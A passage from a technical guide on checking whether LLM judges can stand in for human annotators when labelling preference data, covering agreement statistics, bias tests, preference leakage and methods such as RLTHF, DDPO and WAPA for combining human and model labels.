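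That result does not show the remaining labels are better. Somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 will be consistent almost automatically, so the filter may favour people who see harm in nearly everything. The researchers say it is unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Repeated items are therefore safer to use for measuring how stable the labels are than for deciding whom to exclude. A small set is enough to start with, and letting annotators answer "about the same" or "can't say" reduces forced choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, choices marked "slightly better" were much less stable than those marked "much better", so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices. This makes the test less noisy but also easier, and a judge that passes it may still be overconfident about close calls.

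### Adjudicate without deleting disagreement

In adjudication, a senior person usually reads the disputed items and picks the correct label. This works when an annotator has misread the question or got a fact wrong. Gao and colleagues' senior expert kept the annotator's original label unless there was clear evidence against it, which is a sensible default. But if an unclear rule caused the dispute, the developer should rewrite the rule and have the affected items relabelled.

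A dispute about values needs different treatment. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study said, "There's no blood test for a good response." A senior psychiatrist who overruled the strictest rater on boundaries would only be replacing one defensible standard with another. Averaging wouldn't settle the dispute either, because the most lenient psychiatrist's boundary scores averaged 3.8 and the strictest's averaged 2.1, and the midpoint of about 3 reflects a standard that neither of them holds.

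The reference set should therefore keep every original label, with its reasons and any stated clinical approach, and store the adjudicator's decision separately. If the developer has to choose a side, for example on whether the chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, readers can then see that this was a policy decision and who made it. Jafari and colleagues also suggest using disagreement as a warning. Where experts differ sharply, as they did over suicide and psychosis, the chatbot could behave more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person.

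## Testing synthetic labels against human ones

With a reference set in hand, a developer can have the judge label the same pairs and count the disagreements. The counting is easy, but the result is only trustworthy if the developer chose the pairs sensibly and decided beforehand what would count as failure. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the pairs that the judge will label for training. Add extra pairs from risky slices, such as a language, topic or user group where errors are likely or costly.
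2. Have several people label the pairs independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Set a pass mark for the whole sample and for each slice before running the judge.
4. Run the judge. Measure how often it agrees with people and whether its errors lean in one direction.
5. Compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.
6. Repeat the test when the judge, its prompt or the data changes. A company may update a hosted model without renaming it, so the developer should record the version and date.

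Developers usually try several prompts and keep the best, so they need a separate set of human labels to test the one they keep. Suppose ten prompts would all agree with people 78% of the time in the long run. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score on a test of 100 pairs will be about 84% by chance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Noisy but Valid* choosing the judge on one set of labels and testing it on another.

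*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check a judge with fewer human labels. It drew 20 random subsets of a dataset and measured how closely the judge's scores matched other models' scores on each. People then labelled only the subset where this match was nearest to the figure for the whole dataset. Across 15 datasets, the method estimated the judge's reliability with 18.7% less error than random selection did, and it needed 32.5% fewer annotations. However, it assumes that disagreement among models is a good guide to disagreement between the judge and people, which may be false where models make the same mistakes. The usual margins of error also do not apply. The method therefore suits quick checks during development better than a final test.

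### What an agreement figure means

Raw agreement is the share of items that the judge and a person label the same way. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both labellers chose at random but kept their own proportions of each label. In preference pairs with the answers in random order, each position wins about half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is then twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information.

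Kappa is more useful than raw agreement when one label is rare. Suppose people reject 50 of 1,000 answers as unsafe, and the judge rejects 10 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950. Raw agreement is 95%, the same as for a judge that approved every answer. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.26.

The problem is clearer from the judge's true positive rate, the share of bad answers it catches, which here is 10 of 50, or 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of good answers it wrongly rejects, is 10 of 950, or about 1%. ("Positive" here means a failed answer.) Neither answer in a preference pair is naturally the positive one, but a developer can still measure the direction of errors by counting, for example, how often the judge picks the bolder answer when people picked the cautious one, and the reverse.

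How often a synthetic judge should agree with human labels depends on how often people agree with each other. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, which gives $a = 0.84$, so even a perfect judge would match a single annotator on only 84% of pairs. A judge that matched on 82% would be close to that maximum. If annotators agreed 95% of the time, the maximum would be 97%, and the same 82% would mean the judge was making many mistakes itself.

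### An overall pass that hides a failure

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 500 pairs. The pass mark is 75%, and the low end of the 95% confidence interval has to clear it. The judge agrees with people on 410 pairs, or 82%. The margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18 / 500}$, about 3.4 points, so the low end is 78.6% and the judge passes. The developer then splits the total:

| Pairs | Agreements | Raw agreement | 95% interval | Kappa, balanced labels |
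|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 410 | 82% | 79–85% | 0.64 |
| 450 general pairs | 387 | 86% | 83–89% | 0.72 |
| 50 pairs from a sensitive slice | 23 | 46% | 32–60% | −0.08 |

On the sensitive slice, the judge did slightly worse than chance. Fifty pairs are too few to show that its true accuracy is below chance, because the interval reaches 60%. But 60% is well below the pass mark, so the developer has enough evidence to stop using the judge on this slice.

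The next step is to read the 27 disagreements. If the judge picked the more secular answer in about half of them, the disagreements may be random. If it picked that answer in 24 of them, its labels probably reflect a different norm from the annotators', and a model trained on those labels would learn that norm.

If the developer added extra pairs from the slice, the overall figure also needs reweighting. If the slice makes up only 2% of the real data, overall agreement would be $0.98 \times 86\% + 0.02 \times 46\% = 85.2\%$, which makes the failure on the slice even harder to notice.

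A good judge can also fail because a slice is small. With 50 pairs, the judge needs 43 agreements (86%) for the low end of the interval to clear 75%. With 200 pairs, about 81% is enough. The developer should therefore choose the size of each slice and its pass mark together.

### Can the judge stand in for an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether an LLM judge represents a group of human annotators about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

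1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with Anna.
3. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as Anna's, and give Anna a point if hers is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get one.
4. Divide each total by the number of items. Call the results $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ and $\rho_{\text{Anna}}$.
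5. Test the null hypothesis that $\rho_{\text{judge}} \le \rho_{\text{Anna}} - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Rejecting it counts as a win for the judge.
6. Repeat this with each of the other annotators left out, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the annotators.

For example, imagine 100 pairs on which Anna and the judge tie 70 times, the judge is closer to the others 12 times, and Anna is closer 18 times. Then $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.82 and $\rho_{\text{Anna}}$ is 0.88. The test statistic is

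$$t = \frac{(\rho_{\text{Anna}} - \rho_{\text{judge}}) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$, the standard deviation of the difference in points per item, is 0.55. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $t$ is −2.56 and the p-value is about 0.006, so the judge wins. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $t$ is −0.73 and it doesn't.

So a judge can win even though Anna was closer to the group more often. Passing means the judge isn't much worse than a person, given what it saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, since expert labels cost more and are more reliable. This is awkward in medicine, where experts are expensive but mistakes can do serious harm. The researchers accept that the consequences of errors can justify another value. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can decide the result, so a developer who makes it after seeing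 the results can usually get the verdict they want. With $\varepsilon$ above 0.3, the four models in the researchers' analysis passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05 they failed on almost every one.

At least one model passed with at least one prompt on nine of the ten datasets. No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset of preference comparisons. That failure is weak evidence about current judges, because the models date from 2024 and most MT-Bench items had only two annotators, so leaving one out left only one for comparison.

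The results also varied within datasets, so each quality needs its own test, as does each domain. On ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed for sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the other nine qualities. On summaries, the small model Mistral 7B passed for factual consistency, apparently because people gave the top score 89% of the time and the model gave it about as often.

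Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as preferences, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on the test. This is reasonable for factual questions, but it is a further limitation on questions of norms, where a judge scores best by ignoring the minority. The researchers propose a variant that gives minority opinions more weight.

### Allowing for the judge's errors

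A judge that passes still makes mistakes, which distort any count based on its labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues show how to account for these mistakes when the labels are pass or fail. Suppose a developer wants evidence that fewer than 10% of a model's answers are unsafe. People label 500 answers, and the judge labels those 500 and 10,000 more.

On the 500, the judge flags 30 of the 50 answers that people called unsafe and 9 of the 450 that they called safe. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 60% and its false positive rate (FPR) 2%. If exactly 10% of answers were unsafe, the judge would therefore flag

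$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha = 0.02 + 0.58 \times 0.10 = 7.8\%$$

Now suppose it flags 8% of the 10,000. The implied true rate is $(0.08 - 0.02)/0.58 = 10.3\%$, which is over the 10% limit even though the flagged rate is under it.

The two error rates are themselves estimates from a small sample, so the method lowers the threshold further. To keep the risk of passing an unsafe model at about 5%, the judge has to flag less than

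$$c' = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

where $n_J$ is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers that people called unsafe and safe. In the example, $c'$ is 6.2%. About 92% of the variance under the square root comes from the two terms for the human-labelled set, so even a million more verdicts from the judge would hardly change the threshold. More human labels would.

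Developers sometimes get a better test by ignoring the judge. If the model's true failure rate were 5%, a test using only the 500 human labels would pass it almost every time, while the test using this lenient judge would pass it about 80% of the time. Feng, Shen and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge's labels help, and a judge that misses 40% of unsafe answers doesn't meet it here. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, their method kept wrongful passes near 5%, and it beat human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference, a rival method that uses human labels to correct the judge's average, usually passed safe models more often, but it doesn't estimate the judge's two error rates, which help developers choose a judge.

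One pair of error rates may not fit all the data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) grouped items by the judge's confidence, estimated separate error rates for each group, and kept each rate within a range that the human labels made plausible. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. Separate rates can also be estimated for slices of the data, but each slice needs enough failures. A slice of 50 human-labelled answers with a 10% failure rate contains about five failures, too few to tell whether the judge catches half of all failures in that slice or nearly all of them.

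### Testing for position, length and self-preference bias

Showing each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, also measures position bias if the developer counts how often the judge's preferred answer changes when the order is swapped. Feng, Wang and colleagues did this with 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) and found inconsistent verdicts for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. Some of these changes may be random, so it helps to run the same order twice as well. If the verdict changes just as often without the swap, position is not the cause.

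A judge that often picks the longer answer may be right to do so, and people favour length too, so a developer testing for length bias can compare the judge's errors in each direction. Suppose that in the 500-pair example people chose the shorter answer in 250 pairs and the longer one in the other 250. If the judge wrongly picked the longer answer in 70 of the first group and the shorter answer in 20 of the second, most of its 90 errors favour the longer answer. This comparison doesn't reveal a bias that the annotators share, but the developer can test for one by padding an answer with repetition and checking whether the judge's score rises.

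**Self-preference.** A judge may also favour its own answers, as GPT-5.5 did with clinical questions. It may pick them more often because they are better, so this test needs human labels too. On pairs that include one of the judge's own answers, the developer measures how often the judge picks its own when people preferred the other answer, then subtracts how often it picks the other answer when people preferred its own. A result near zero means its errors don't favour either side.

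### When the judge is related to the model it labels for

A judge can also favour models trained on its own answers or those of a closely related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against one another on two standard benchmarks.

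The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of its own and a rival judge's ratings of that student. If two judges each give their own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, each student's average is 50% and the score is $(60-50)/50 = 20\%$. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. Between Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively.

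The score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. This could mean neither judge was biased, but two judges with the same bias would also score zero, because the measure only compares them with each other.

Further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini showed that the bias weakens as the relationship becomes more distant:

| Source of the student's training answers | Average leakage score |
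|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| An older or newer series from the same company | 2.8% |

All these students learned by imitating full answers. When the large models supplied only preference labels and the researchers trained the students with DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. So most of the leakage came from training on written answers, and a developer who uses a judge only for labelling faces less risk. The bias also grew with the share of synthetic answers in the training data, with no obvious safe level.

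The judges apparently did not recognise their students' answers, since they identified them about as well as by guessing. But a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Adding a warning about the problem to the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples more than halved the bias.

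Agreement between related models does not validate their labels. Suppose two judges each agree with people on 80% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree with each other on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. If they actually agree on 92%, each is wrong alone on only 4% of pairs, so both are wrong together on 16%. In this case, high agreement shows that the judges share most of their errors, though someone who saw only the 92% would probably take it as a good sign.

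Using a judge from another company reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, as the shared errors in Afrasyab's medical data showed. Only labels from people or a reliable answer key can establish whether models agree because they are right or because they share an error.

### Are human labels too noisy to be the standard?

Feng, Wang and colleagues object to this use of human labels. They point out that annotators agreed with one another on only 66% of comparisons in one well-known dataset and 63% in another. People also miss small errors in long answers and favour answers that confirm their own false beliefs. If human labels are this unreliable, a judge's correct choice may be counted as an error.

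Their alternative, SAGE, needs no human labels because it checks a judge's verdicts only against each other. It uses 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, verdicts that put A above B, B above C, and C above A are inconsistent whatever the right order is.

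| Share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts | Answers from six different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The right-hand column is more worrying for training, because preference labels often compare answers from a single model. Having the judge first write a rubric for each question and then use it for every pair of answers reduced the inconsistency by 16%. Panels of judges also helped a little, while debates between copies of one model usually made the inconsistency worse.

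The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators so that nobody could rely on memory. The 33% for people therefore includes ordinary disagreement between annotators, while each model was compared only with itself. For this reason, the figures don't show that a person is less consistent than Gemini.

SAGE can prove that a judge makes mistakes, since contradictory verdicts can't all be right, but it can't prove that a judge is accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and so is one that ranks every set of answers in exactly the wrong order. Feng, Wang and colleagues did find that consistency and accuracy go together in practice. Across 13 models, the rate of inconsistent verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with errors on LLMBar, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, and 0.89 with errors on another benchmark. But LLMBar's correct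 answers come from people, so the argument for doing without human labels still relies partly on them.

A full SAGE run costs less than $7, so it is a good way to reject bad judges before paying people to label. The remaining judges still need to be compared with human labels, because a consistency check can't show what a community finds acceptable. Human labels are noisy, so it helps to collect several per pair and to compare how often the judge agrees with people with how often people agree with each other.

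### What to report about a judge

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, drew up 45 questions for people who use LLM judges. The questions fall under five headings: the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. Answering all 45 for every small experiment would be excessive, but a judge that labels training data deserves most of them. Combined with the reporting advice from Calderon and colleagues, they suggest that a developer should record at least:

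- the judge's exact version, settings and prompt, and the date of use
- how the developer chose the test items, and whether they include hard cases
- which other models and prompts the developer tried, how they scored, and why the search stopped
- whether the criteria changed after the developer saw early results
- who the annotators were, what instructions and training they had, and how well they agreed
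- the pass mark, any allowance for cost, and the reasons for both
- results for each slice, as well as the total
- whose values the criteria reflect, and what harm a wrong verdict could do

The entries about the trial phase are easy to leave out because they describe work the developer threw away. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a judge scored 82% with its first prompt or with the luckiest of 30. The results for each slice matter just as much. A report giving only "82% agreement, kappa 0.64" for the judge in the 500-pair example would be accurate, but it would leave out the 46% result.

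## Dividing the labelling between people and models

In the 500-pair example, people should label the sensitive pairs, or the developer should leave them out of training, because the judge's labels there are no better than chance. The general pairs are harder to deal with because the judge disagrees with people on about one in seven of them, and nobody knows which ones.

A developer with a limited budget for human labels can have people label the pairs on which the model judge has low confidence, search for labels that are probably wrong, or use a small random sample of human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. In each case, the reference set has to stay separate for testing.

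### Sending uncertain pairs to people

A label is most informative when it is hard to predict. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated annotators comparing 100 items with hidden scores. Its best method favoured pairs whose outcome looked closest to 50/50, given the comparisons so far, and needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Choosing pairs at random and analysing them with the Bradley-Terry formula took more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it. However, the simulated annotators made only random errors, and the simulation had no biased judge.

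With a judge, the developer has to decide how much confidence is enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of human-labelled pairs (usually 500 in their experiments), drawn at random from the same source as the pairs the judge will label.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Among pairs on which the judge's confidence is above it, count how often the judge disagrees with the majority of annotators.
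3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before the limit exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate.

Suppose the developer will let the judge disagree with people on up to 10% of the pairs it labels. At one threshold, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 pairs, or 6%. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the developer can lower the threshold. At a lower threshold, the judge disagrees on 24 of 300 pairs, or 8%, but the upper limit is about 10.4%, which is too high. The method guarantees that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, the judge will agree with people on at least 90% of the pairs it labels.

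The guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence poorly predicts its accuracy, but then few pairs pass the threshold. GPT-4-turbo's own probabilities were much too high. Jung and colleagues got better ones by prompting it five times, each time with five examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaging the results. On Reddit summaries, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.6 to 3.9 percentage points.

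They also saved money by starting with a cheap judge and passing the pairs on which it had low confidence to a stronger one. If the strongest judge also had low confidence, the pair stayed unlabelled. With a target of 90% agreement, the judges labelled 55.7% of the summaries and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

The method does not send the remaining pairs to people, but a developer could. With 100,000 pairs and the same coverage, 44,300 would remain, and labelling them would cost at least $44,300 at Lambert's lowest price. Dropping them is free but changes what the model learns, because it removes many of the cases that divide people. On a set of chatbot conversations, annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on pairs the judges left unlabelled and 90.2% on those they labelled.

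### Errors the judge is sure about

The guarantee is an average, so it can hide a bad slice, just as the total did in the 500-pair example. Choosing pairs by uncertainty will not find such a slice if the judge is confident about it. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and makes 1,500 errors, and the developer can afford 1,000 human labels:

| | Judge at least 90% confident | Judge less confident |
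|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Judge's errors | 800 | 700 |
| Errors found by 1,000 labels on uncertain pairs | 0 | 350 |
| Errors found by 1,000 labels on random pairs | 80 | 70 |
| Errors found by 200 labels on confident pairs and 800 on uncertain ones | 20 | 280 |

If people label only the pairs the model judge is uncertain about, they find the most errors, but they would never see the 800 pairs the judge got wrong with high confidence. A well-calibrated judge does not solve this, because it is still wrong on 10% of the pairs it labels with 90% confidence.

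The mixed plan finds 50 fewer errors than the first one, but 20 of the 300 it finds come from the confident group. Reading those 20 could reveal a pattern in the judge's mistakes, and correcting its prompt might then fix hundreds of labels. The developer should therefore always have people label a random sample of the pairs the judge is sure about. A sample of 200 may still miss a rare problem, since one that affects 1% of the confident pairs has a 13% chance ($0.99^{200}$) of not appearing in it.

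The mixed plan also needs weighting. Its raw error rate is 30%, twice the true 15%, because the developer favoured difficult pairs. Each confident pair had a 2.5% chance of selection and so counts for 40 pairs, while each uncertain pair had a 40% chance and counts for 2.5. Weighting the 20 errors among confident pairs and the 280 among uncertain pairs gives $20 \times 40 + 280 \times 2.5 = 1{,}500$ errors, which matches the true total. The calculation only works if the developer selects pairs at random within each group and records the chances of selection.

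### Correcting the labels most likely to be wrong

A judge's confidence is not the only clue to its errors. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on a judge's labels and looked for labels that the reward model itself did not reproduce. Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task and of a good answer.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.
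3. They sort the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned, while a small or negative one means it doesn't. Two sharp bends in the sorted curve roughly mark where the reliable labels end and the unreliable ones begin.
4. They reverse the labels with the most negative gaps automatically. People label the pairs next to these.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with GPT-4o's more reliable labels. Then they repeat the process.

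The researchers used 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue, and 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then relabelled the full dataset.

| | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
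| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy after relabelling the full dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| Win rate, trained on GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates compare models trained with DPO to their starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Human labels were essential to the improvement. When the researchers ran five rounds without them, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

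These results probably overstate what 6% of human labels can do. Xu and colleagues took the human labels from the existing datasets, trained a reward model on them, and reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. This made the "human" labels unusually easy for a reward model to predict. They defend the change by showing that models trained on the altered labels won more often (55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF). But Claude judged those comparisons, and some of the reversed labels may have recorded real minority preferences.

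RLTHF can also miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns that pattern, and the biased labels end up among those that look most reliable. A correct label for a shorter answer may look like a mistake, and step 4 could reverse it. People do check a sample of the most reliable-looking labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from human labels instead. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and curated 26 million of them for training. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, annotators carefully labelled a "gold" set. A reward model trained on LLM labels then predicted the gold labels. The researchers retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool for each gold pair the model got wrong, but only one for a pair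 where it assigned the correct label 90% probability. Several LLMs labelled the new pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples, and the cycle ran eight times.

Comparing the reward model's labels with gold labels can expose an error even when the model is confident, but only if the gold set contains an example of that kind of error. The annotators could consult LLMs as long as they made the final decision themselves, so some of the LLMs' errors may have entered the gold labels.

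The second stage used no new human labels. Liu and colleagues kept existing labels without further checks wherever the reward model confidently agreed with them, so any confident error that survived the first stage could spread through millions of pairs. On seven benchmarks, their best model with 8 billion parameters still outperformed all existing open reward models, including those with 70 billion parameters. They report that removing parts of the process confirmed the importance of the human labels.

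### Subtracting the judge's bias

Searching for individual errors does not measure a judge's overall bias. Shen and colleagues note that most evaluation pipelines treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough remedies, such as combining several prompts. A small random sample of human labels allows a more exact correction.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two answers. A model judge picks the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the judge picks it in 63% and people pick it in 54%. The judge's rate is 9 points too high on these pairs, so the corrected estimate is $62 - 9 = 53\%$.

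The human labels alone give 54%, so the judge barely changes the estimate, but it does make it more precise. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 17% of the 400 pairs. In 52 pairs the judge chose the longer answer and people the shorter one, and in 16 it was the other way round. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.17 - 0.09^2}{400}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

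The 400 human labels alone have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46/400}$, or 2.5 points. Reducing it to 2.1 points without the judge would take about 580 human labels, so the judge's 10,400 labels add as much precision as about 180 more human labels.

The developer can do better by giving the judge less weight. Multiplying both of its percentages by 0.66 gives $54 + 0.66 \times (62 - 63) = 53.3\%$, and makes the 400 labels worth nearly 700. Labelling more pairs with the judge hardly helps after that. With unlimited labels from the judge, the value of each human label rises by a factor of at most

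$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so the 400 labels can never be worth more than about 720. When each side wins half the pairs, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. A judge that agrees with people 78% of the time then raises the value of a human label by a factor of 1.5 at most, and a factor of four requires about 93% agreement.

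### A limit on the saving

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 800 human labels without the judge would still need at least 400 with it.

A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. In this case, the human labels are correct, each answer is either right or wrong, and the model gets at least half the answers right. "No more accurate" means that the share of answers the judge grades correctly is no larger than the share the model gets right. If both shares are 80%, the judge is most useful when all its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. Even then, $\rho^2$ is only 0.375, and each human label is worth 1.6 labels used without the judge.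 In general, the maximum is twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches two only as the model becomes nearly perfect.

The condition often applies to a new model that is better than any available judge. A judge that is clearly stronger than the model can save more human labelling. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

The theorem concerns estimates of how good a model is, so it does not strictly apply to the example about length, although the saving there is similar. It also does not limit how useful a judge's labels can be in training. Lee and colleagues' results on helpful dialogue suggest that a model can learn a lot from labels that are too biased to measure its performance accurately.

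### Correcting the bias during training

Adding the human labels to the judge's does not remove the judge's bias from the training data. In the example about length, combining 400 human labels with 10,000 from the judge would still leave the longer answer winning 61.7% of the time.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the subtraction to the training loss instead. Their method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), minimises

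$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge's pairs}} \ell(\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled pairs}} w\,[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual DPO loss, $\hat z$ is the judge's label and $z$ is the human label. The first part trains on the judge's labels, and the second subtracts the error they cause, measured on the pairs that people also labelled. The weight $w$ is 1 if both sets of answers come from the same model, and otherwise adjusts for the difference.

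For the share of comparisons that the longer answer wins, the corrected loss has slope $\sigma(g) - (0.62 - 0.63 + 0.54)$, where $g$ is the reward gap. Training settles where this is zero, at $\sigma(g) = 0.53$, which is a gap of 0.12. The judge's labels alone give a gap of 0.49. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the longer one ends up with 77% of their combined probability with the correction and 99% without it.

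Xia and colleagues tested DDPO by randomly reversing 40% of the labels in existing datasets and restoring the true label for 20% of the pairs. Models trained with DDPO won 78.8% of comparisons with reference summaries, while ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 65.0% and DPO on all the true labels won 80.4%. On dialogue, the corresponding figures were 67.1%, 55.3% and 68.0%.

Those improvements are large, but random reversals imitate a biased judge poorly because they favour no particular kind of answer. A more realistic test used a small Qwen model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. DDPO had a win rate of 79.1%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary DPO and 83.7% for DPO trained on all the larger model's labels. No people took part, and the larger model also decided the wins, so the test shows only that DDPO can bring a model's behaviour closer to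 a chosen standard.

The paper's theory also indicates how many human labels the correction needs. The human-labelled set adds an error that grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. If a better judge reduces disagreement from 20% to 5%, a quarter as many labels give the same bound. The correction is much less precise for a small slice of the data. If only 20 of the 400 human-labelled pairs come from that slice, and the judge's errors there resemble those in the whole sample, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 9 points.

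### Choosing whose labels to buy

A random sample may contain few labels from a small group, and a search for errors may use most of the human labels on people the judge already predicts fairly well. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, therefore choose which person to ask as well as which pair to ask about. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), scores each person by how accurately the training labels represent them. The score is one minus the average squared error of those labels, and a human label has no error.

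The true preferences are unknown until people give them, so WAPA estimates the errors by comparing the judge's predictions with those of other models. If the judge gives answer A a probability of $\hat p$ and the other models average $\mu$, the expected squared error is

$$s = \mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\mu)\hat p^2$$

When every model gives 50%, $s$ is 0.25. When the judge gives 95% and the others average 30%, $s$ is 0.63, so WAPA gives this pair priority even though the judge is confident. But if the other models also give 95%, $s$ is 0.05. WAPA can find a judge's own confident errors but not those that all the models share, so the random human sample is still necessary.

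The value of asking about a pair is roughly proportional to

$$s \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $w$ is the person's fixed priority and $U$ is their current score. Here $\rho$ is not a correlation but a setting for how much the worst-served people matter. At $\rho = 1$, only the fixed priorities and the expected errors count. At $\rho = -5$, reducing an error for somebody with a score of 0.75 counts 2.4 times as much as for somebody with 0.95. WAPA picks the most valuable pair, updates that person's score, and repeats until the budget runs out.

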